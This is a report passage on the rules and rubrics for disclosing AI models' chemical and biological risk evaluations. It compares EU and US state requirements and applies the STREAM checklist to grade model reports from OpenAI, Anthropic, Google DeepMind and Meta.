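| Population studied | Partly required. They compare scores with human baselines where applicable, but the text doesn't specifically ask who took part | Not required |
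| Link to a decision | Required. They justify the decision to proceed and explain how they made it | Partly required. A general framework describes how assessments feed into deployment decisions, but they needn't explain the effect of a particular result |

The EU text also requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. This is one of its most useful requirements, because five samples could be enough to show that a filter had blocked most of the answers or that the software had recorded blanks.

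The state laws require much less. Read literally, they would allow a summary such as "We tested for biological risk and found that the model was below our threshold." But they also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that reported a low score without mentioning that the model had refused half the questions might have trouble relying on that exception.

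The states' definition of catastrophic risk affects which tests developers have to summarise. It covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore clearly covers a test in which the model attacks a simulated network by itself, but it may not cover an uplift study in which novices direct the model throughout an attack. The EU Code, however, expressly includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors in cyberspace.

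The definition also excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use the exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, which helps prevent the ratcheting that McCaslin and colleagues warn about.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires audits. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict their notes. They check whether the developer obeyed the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, but they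 don't have to judge the quality of its virology test.

All three states accept the required information as part of a system card or model card, so a developer doesn't need to write a separate report for each. A model report that met STREAM's criteria would already contain most of the missing facts.

### GovAI's proposals for the EU

The EU Code asks for the right kinds of information but lets developers decide how to present it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026, argues that this makes the AI Office's job harder. Developers use different methods, baselines and formats, so the Office can't easily compare their biological evaluations. They also pay less consistent attention to settings such as trusted-access programmes, and the Office has little information about how they respond to new findings.

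GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas, one of which is a standard format for reporting biological uplift. The Code lists uplift studies as a possible method but doesn't specify how to report them. A good format would have a line for each part of the estimand and give the number of successes and participants in each group. Studies as different as the Active Site trial and Zhang and colleagues' study would still not be comparable, but the format would stop people from comparing their headline figures by mistake.

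Another priority is to link capability thresholds to specific responses. The Code already calls for a high-level description of the safeguards a developer would need at each risk tier, but a phrase like "stronger deployment protections" might satisfy that. A specific response could be much easier to check. For example, a developer might promise that if access to a model raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, it will apply biology filters to all unverified accounts within a week and notify the AI Office. The Office could then ask when the filters went live.

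GovAI also wants developers to evaluate trusted-access deployments. The Code requires developers to describe how the safeguards differ between versions on the market, but a description doesn't show what a vetted user, or someone who stole that user's password, could do with the model.

Its proposal for monitoring and escalation after release would address a weakness in the incident deadlines. The Code's deadlines start when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its users poorly might never have to report anything. The remaining priority is to report how well safeguards work and how easily people can defeat them. GovAI had already proposed this in more detail in June.

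Developers could adopt some of this immediately, but other parts need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027.

### Developers still choose the definitions and tests

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, objects that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves," according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The EU Code and California's SB 53 only partly change this. CSET notes that developers under the EU Code still decide how much risk is acceptable, and that the public may see little of their reasoning. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" centred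 on transparency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough.

With this discretion, a developer could define its biological threshold as designing a new pandemic virus without any human help, pick a test that no current model can pass, and truthfully report that its model is below the threshold. It would not have reported whether the model could help a novice make a known virus, and the state laws might not require it to.

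The EU Code makes this harder by requiring risk tiers to be measurable and based on capabilities, with at least one tier above anything the model has reached. Tests must be at least state of the art, and evaluators must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. The AI Office can therefore object that a test is too weak even though the developer chose it. CSET adds that setting the tiers in advance prevents a company from becoming more tolerant of risk just before a release, though a company can still start with a generous limit.

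The main constraint in the state laws is that developers must follow the frameworks they publish. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, including a breach of the developer's own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. This makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company takes on much less legal risk by promising "appropriate testing" than by promising to test every release with its filters off.

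Lawmakers have a good reason not to specify particular tests, since models can saturate a benchmark within months. But they should require developers to report the model version, the test conditions and the people studied, because readers need those facts whatever test a developer uses. New York may be able to add this requirement without another law, because the RAISE Act allows the new office to consider additional reporting requirements where they would help safety and transparency.

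### Burden and trade secrets

Detailed reports take staff time, and a small company may struggle to produce them. The state laws deal with this mainly through the $500 million revenue threshold. The EU Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail, and any developer can cover several closely related models in one report.

The EU burden could still spread to more companies. In a statement published the day the European Commission released the safety chapter, the experts who chaired its drafting said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise or refine the threshold and expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Hundreds of detailed reports would do little good if the office lacked the staff to read them.

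The Code also exempts a model from some duties, including outside evaluation and publication of a summary, if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. The exemption avoids pointless repetition, but it is risky when benchmarks are saturated. A developer that uses it should show that its benchmarks can still tell the two models apart.

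Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit what the public sees than to limit what regulators and reviewers see. A scaffold that took months to build has commercial value, and a rival could copy it from a published report. The EU Code therefore requires developers to send the Model Report to the AI Office under confidentiality rules, and they can redact it only where national security law requires them to. Confidential files can still leak, so the most hazardous ones may be safer on the developer's premises, where reviewers can read them without taking copies.

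In the US states, developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The public still can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to compare the two versions. Elsewhere, a developer could ask whoever writes its attestation to check the reason for each redaction and to say publicly if any hid a result that would have changed the conclusion.

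## Checking a finished report against the standard

A reviewer can use STREAM to score how much a model report discloses, and doesn't need access to the model or the test to do so. McCaslin and colleagues allow three grades for each criterion: 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion has a "minimum" that earns the half point, and most have further items that earn "full credit".

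### How to grade a report

1. Take the whole model report, including its appendices, and nothing else.
2. List every chemical and biological benchmark in the report and grade each one separately. Leave out red-teaming and uplift studies.
3. Decide which criteria apply. A multiple-choice test, for example, needs no information about graders.
4. For each criterion, copy out the passage that comes closest to meeting it. If any item in the minimum is missing, the grade is 0. If they are all there, it is 0.5. Give 1 only if the passage also has all or most of the full-credit items.
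5. If the developer withheld a detail because it was sensitive, count the detail as present only if the report includes an attestation.
6. Grade the five interpretation criteria once for the whole report.
7. Ask a second person to grade the report separately, settle any differences, and show the developer the result before publishing it.

A report must meet every part of a criterion's minimum, or it gets a 0 for that criterion. For example, one minimum requires a developer to report its instructions to expert graders and whether the graders knew which answers came from a model. A developer that spends two pages on the instructions but never mentions what the graders knew gets a 0. This rule stops a long passage from earning credit for its length.

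Other rules are easier to meet. A developer can describe its threat models and model versions once, as long as readers can tell which ones apply to each test. If the model answered every question in a benchmark, stating the number of questions is enough for a score of 1. A developer doesn't have to give score thresholds for a test that it says contributed little to its safety assessment.

A total score doesn't show which criteria a report missed. If one report fully satisfies ten of 20 applicable criteria and does not address the other ten, and another partly satisfies all 20, both score 10 out of 20. But the first may have left out the model version and the safeguards. A reviewer should therefore publish the number of criteria at each grade and a list of what is missing.

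### How three reports from spring 2025 scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, October 2025) uses the rubric to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, so the grades show what developers chose to disclose before they had the checklist.

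For most tests, two of the three researchers graded each criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. Only one did this first round for Gemini, for lack of time. All three then discussed every grade and settled a few disagreements by majority vote. They also sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections.

Taking the best grade that any test in any report earned on each criterion, Reed and colleagues found that developers had fully satisfied 8 of 23 criteria and partly satisfied another 8. No report met the remaining 7. Individual tests did much worse than this combined result:

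| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, open-ended laboratory protocol questions | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4, best test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best tests | 5 of 19 |

The gap between the combined result and the individual results is encouraging because it means developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. The next table gives examples from each of STREAM's categories.

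| Category | What a developer disclosed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Anthropic gave a threshold for each benchmark | No report included an example question |
| Test construction | OpenAI explained how it had changed the protocol questions | OpenAI did not explain how its answer format might affect virology scores |
| Elicitation | Many reports had some basic information | No report had full details |
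| Model performance | Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology test | OpenAI and Anthropic gave none for theirs |
| Baseline | OpenAI and Anthropic gave experts' virology scores | Google DeepMind compared its model only with other Gemini models |
| Interpretation | OpenAI said it set "indicative thresholds" in advance | No report stated concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion |

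Two of these omissions changed what a reader would have concluded. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, so the newer model looked no better. SecureBio later ran its recommended version, in which a model has to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may simply have stopped distinguishing between the models. (OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after its report.)

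The Gemini report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat outperformed earlier Gemini models on each of six tests. When the researchers added published expert scores, they found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This is far more worrying than a modest gain over earlier models. However, one of the six comparisons favors Gemini because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

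Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven criteria that no report met: an example question, full details of elicitation, and falsification conditions. An example question is easy to supply, since OpenAI had already published redacted ones in 2024. It would have helped most with private tests such as Anthropic's 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", where readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Details of elicitation may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers, so Reed and colleagues suggest showing them to an outsider who can attest to them. Falsification conditions are the hardest to supply, because developers weigh many kinds of evidence together. Reed and colleagues would accept it if a developer published a set of results that would indicate a higher risk, without a binding promise to act on them.

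These were among the most detailed reports of their time. Other companies had published too little to grade, so the results reflect the industry's better reporting.

### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Epoch AI reviewed more companies in June 2025 but applied a much less demanding standard. It counted a model as evaluated if its developer reported a biological test and gave at least a line or two about the method and results. To Epoch AI's knowledge, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released nothing about whether they had run such tests.

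The other four varied widely. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies described most of their other evaluations in so little detail that Epoch AI could do little more than take their word for the results.

Its best example is a threshold in the Claude Opus 4 report. Anthropic tested whether its model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of people who had only the internet. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no result could have crossed it. Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether the threshold could be reached.

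Epoch AI accepts that hazards probably justify some of this secrecy, but thinks they are unlikely to explain all of it, because reports also leave out details that seem harmless, such as the maximum score on a test, which would not help a terrorist. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards, because the evidence could not rule out a serious risk.

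At least one of the four silent companies, xAI, has since included an assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

### A worked grading from 2026

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, dated 11 May 2026, covers CWM, an open-weight coding model. Meta's tests of the model included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which it scored 23.8%. The grades below are our own and cover five of STREAM's criteria.

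| Criterion | Evidence in Meta's report | What is missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | "pre-release testing" of "Code World Model (CWM)" | Whether the tested weights were the ones Meta released | 0 |
| Safeguards | "we do not include malicious fine-tuning"; refusal rate of 0.0% | What safety training CWM had | 0.5 |
| Number of items | "text-only subset (101 questions)" | The size of the full test | 0.5 |
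| Uncertainty | 23.8 ± 6.2, from a "multilevel bootstrap procedure" | The exact number of runs of this test | 1 |
| Human baseline | "Human Expert", 22.0 ± 0.0 | Which questions the experts answered | 0.5 |

The total is 2.5 out of 5, and Meta could have raised it with a few sentences. SecureBio states in its publications that the full virology test has 322 questions, but that doesn't count because Meta's readers would have to look it up. Adding "of 322" would have earned the other half point.

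The 0 for model version is the most serious grade. Meta probably tested the weights it released, since it treats the results as applying to them, but it never says so. It also doesn't say whether the tested model had the same safety training as the released one. A report on an open-weight release should state both.

Meta earns its full mark for uncertainty. It draws 101 questions at random from the 101 in the test, allowing repeats, and then draws at random from the model's attempts at each. It averages the results, repeats the process 1,000 times and calculates the interval from the spread of the averages. The interval therefore covers both the choice of questions and the model's own randomness, which the interval in STREAM's sample text appears not to do. Meta reports only that each test used at least 625 prompts, which implies at least seven runs of the 101 questions.

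The expert baseline has two problems. Its interval of ±0.0 can't be right, because a group of people would not all get the same score. Meta's figure of 22.0% is also very close to the 22.1% that Epoch AI quotes for experts on the original test, which includes questions with images. If Meta took its figure from that test, the experts and CWM answered different sets of questions, and Meta's statement that CWM is "roughly on par" with experts is unreliable.

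This matters less for Meta's main conclusion, that CWM adds little to what other open models already offer. On the same 101 questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7 ± 8.3. The gap between the two models is about 17 points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 27 points even if their scores are treated as independent. A reviewer should therefore check which claim each missing detail affects before deciding how much the grade matters.

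SecureBio's December account of GPT-6.2 Astra, discussed earlier, covers the same virology test and fills several of these gaps. It identifies each variant by its safeguards, specifies the full test with images, reports at least ten runs and explains that SecureBio left out refused answers. A reader can see that GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% and CWM's 23.8% come from different sets of questions. However, the account summarizes a longer technical report, and a reviewer should grade that report instead. OpenAI gets credit for what SecureBio publishes only if OpenAI repeats it in its own model report.

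OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biological evaluations used to assess the High threshold from those used to assess the Critical one, and lists "additional informational assessments" under a third heading. Other developers could copy this layout, which shows readers which tests to scrutinise first.

Two passages that Turner quotes from the card show how a few words can affect a grade. One mentions 21 results in OpenAI's test of predicting experiments. This nearly establishes the number of items, but a grader would want to know whether each result produced one question or several. In the other, about a simulated laboratory test by Sequitur Research, OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift, so readers know not to treat the score as evidence that the model is safe.

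### Warning signs and the questions to ask

Some problems are easy to miss because the report discloses them in a single sentence. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* compares a biology model with GPT-5.5 Pro and mentions that GPT-5.5 Pro had roughly ten times the inference budget (the computation a model may use to answer). A reader who saw only the scores could underestimate the biology model. In its August report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says it ran all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. An attacker might well choose a higher setting.

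The table lists signs like these, with a question for the developer.

| Warning sign | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The product has a stronger mode than the one tested | xAI tested Grok 4.20 with one agent unless stated, but customers can also run it with several | What does it score in its strongest mode? |
| Safety tests used only the lowest reasoning setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | How often does it refuse harmful requests at the highest setting? |
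| The models compared had different budgets | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | What are the scores with equal budgets? |
| A threshold may be out of reach | Five times a baseline of 25% | What is the highest possible score, and what result would have crossed the threshold? |
| A new model scores the same as the old one | o3 and o1 on the easier virology test | Can this version of the test still tell strong models apart? |
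| The only comparison is with the developer's own models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | What do experts score on the same questions in the same format? |
| The model took part of a test | CWM on 101 virology questions | What did the experts score on that part? |
| A private test has no sample question | Anthropic's 33 weapons questions | Can you publish one question with the hazardous parts removed? |
| The report gives two figures for one thing | Meta gives 1,273 questions for a biology test in the main text and 1,283 in an appendix | Which is right, and how many did you score? |

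A reviewer who can ask only one or two questions should choose those whose answers could move a result across a threshold. For example, a stronger mode that nobody tested could change the conclusion. The mismatch in Meta's question counts matters less because it is probably a typing error, and ten questions out of nearly 1,300 would barely change the score.

Reviewers get more useful answers when they ask for a number or a specific fact. A developer can simply answer "yes" to "Was your elicitation adequate?", whereas the answer to "How many hours did you spend, and was the score still rising when you stopped?" gives the reviewer something to assess. The grade should change only if the developer adds the answer to the report, where every reader can see it, rather than answering privately.

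### Objections to grading by checklist

A report can fully meet the standard even if the test it describes is poor. In Meta's report, for example, CWM scored 78.1 ± 2.3 on the WMDP-Bio benchmark, a precise result from well over 1,000 questions. But Epoch AI thinks that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than the practical work of making a weapon. Meta could disclose everything about this test and readers would still learn little about whether CWM could help a novice in a laboratory.

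McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can meet the standard even if its test is poor, since full disclosure at least lets outsiders see the test's flaws. This reasoning holds as long as somebody checks. A reviewer should judge what the report discloses separately from whether the test supports the developer's claim, because a single score would let good disclosure make up for a bad test.

Checklists can also encourage superficial compliance, in which a developer supplies the easy facts and is vague about the rest. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping items that would tell a reviewer little and by asking for specific facts, which a developer can't replace with a general assurance. For example, a reviewer can ask whether a report describes the question-writers' experience and whether anyone checked the answer key independently, instead of asking whether it describes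 how the test was developed.

The defence is only partial, because the grades give every criterion equal weight. A company can quickly raise its total by reporting the number of questions and the name of its automated grader, without reporting attempts to defeat its safeguards. Reviewers can reduce this temptation by naming, before they start, the few criteria that are essential for interpreting a score, and reporting the results for those first.

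A checklist cannot detect false statements, so a report with invented figures could get a full score. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Reviewers need attestations, audits or their own tests to find out whether the disclosures are true.

The third objection is that graders may disagree. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this by clarifying the wording after their five-person trial, but Reed and colleagues still found that some subjective judgement was unavoidable. All three graders in the Reed paper had helped write STREAM, so their ability to reach agreement is little evidence of how closely people who had not worked on it would agree. The paper also doesn't report how often the graders agreed before discussion, although STREAM's criteria for developers include this statistic when experts mark a model's answers.

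Two careful people could grade Meta's virology test quite differently. A lenient grader might give 0.5 for the model version, assuming Meta tested the model it released, and 1 for the number of items, because "text-only" explains how Meta chose the questions. This would raise the total from 2.5 to 3.5. A strict grader might give 0 for safeguards because Meta doesn't list them, 0.5 for uncertainty because it doesn't explicitly state the number of runs, and 0 for the baseline because it doesn't describe the experts. This would lower the total from 2.5 to 1.

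However, both graders would agree that Meta did not give the size of the full test or state that the tested weights were the ones it released. The list of missing facts is therefore more reliable than the score, and more useful to the developer, who can act on it without accepting the grade. If a reviewer publishes the quoted passage and the missing item beside each grade, readers can apply a stricter or more lenient standard themselves.

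McCaslin and colleagues also tried to keep the burden on developers low. They wrote their own sample answers, found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and provided a three-page template. The gaps in Meta's report support this finding, since most would take one line to fill.

The standard's effect on what developers do is harder to show. Some reports have improved since spring 2025. Meta published its temperature, token limit and other settings, along with the full text of the six prompts it tried on its biology questions. None of the three earlier reports gave full details of elicitation. xAI began to report biological tests. But Meta's list of references doesn't include STREAM, and new reporting duties in the EU and California arrived during the same period, so either company might have made its changes anyway.

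Reporting doesn't always improve with time. Epoch AI noted that the biological section of OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini appeared substantially shorter than the ones in its o1 and o3-mini reports. Reed and colleagues had the overall impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they graded only one report from each company.

A better test would be to have graders who didn't help write STREAM grade each company's reports from before and after the standard appeared in August 2025. If STREAM had an effect, the largest gains should be on items that it requires and the new laws don't, such as an example question. Gains only on items that the laws also require would suggest that the laws caused them.
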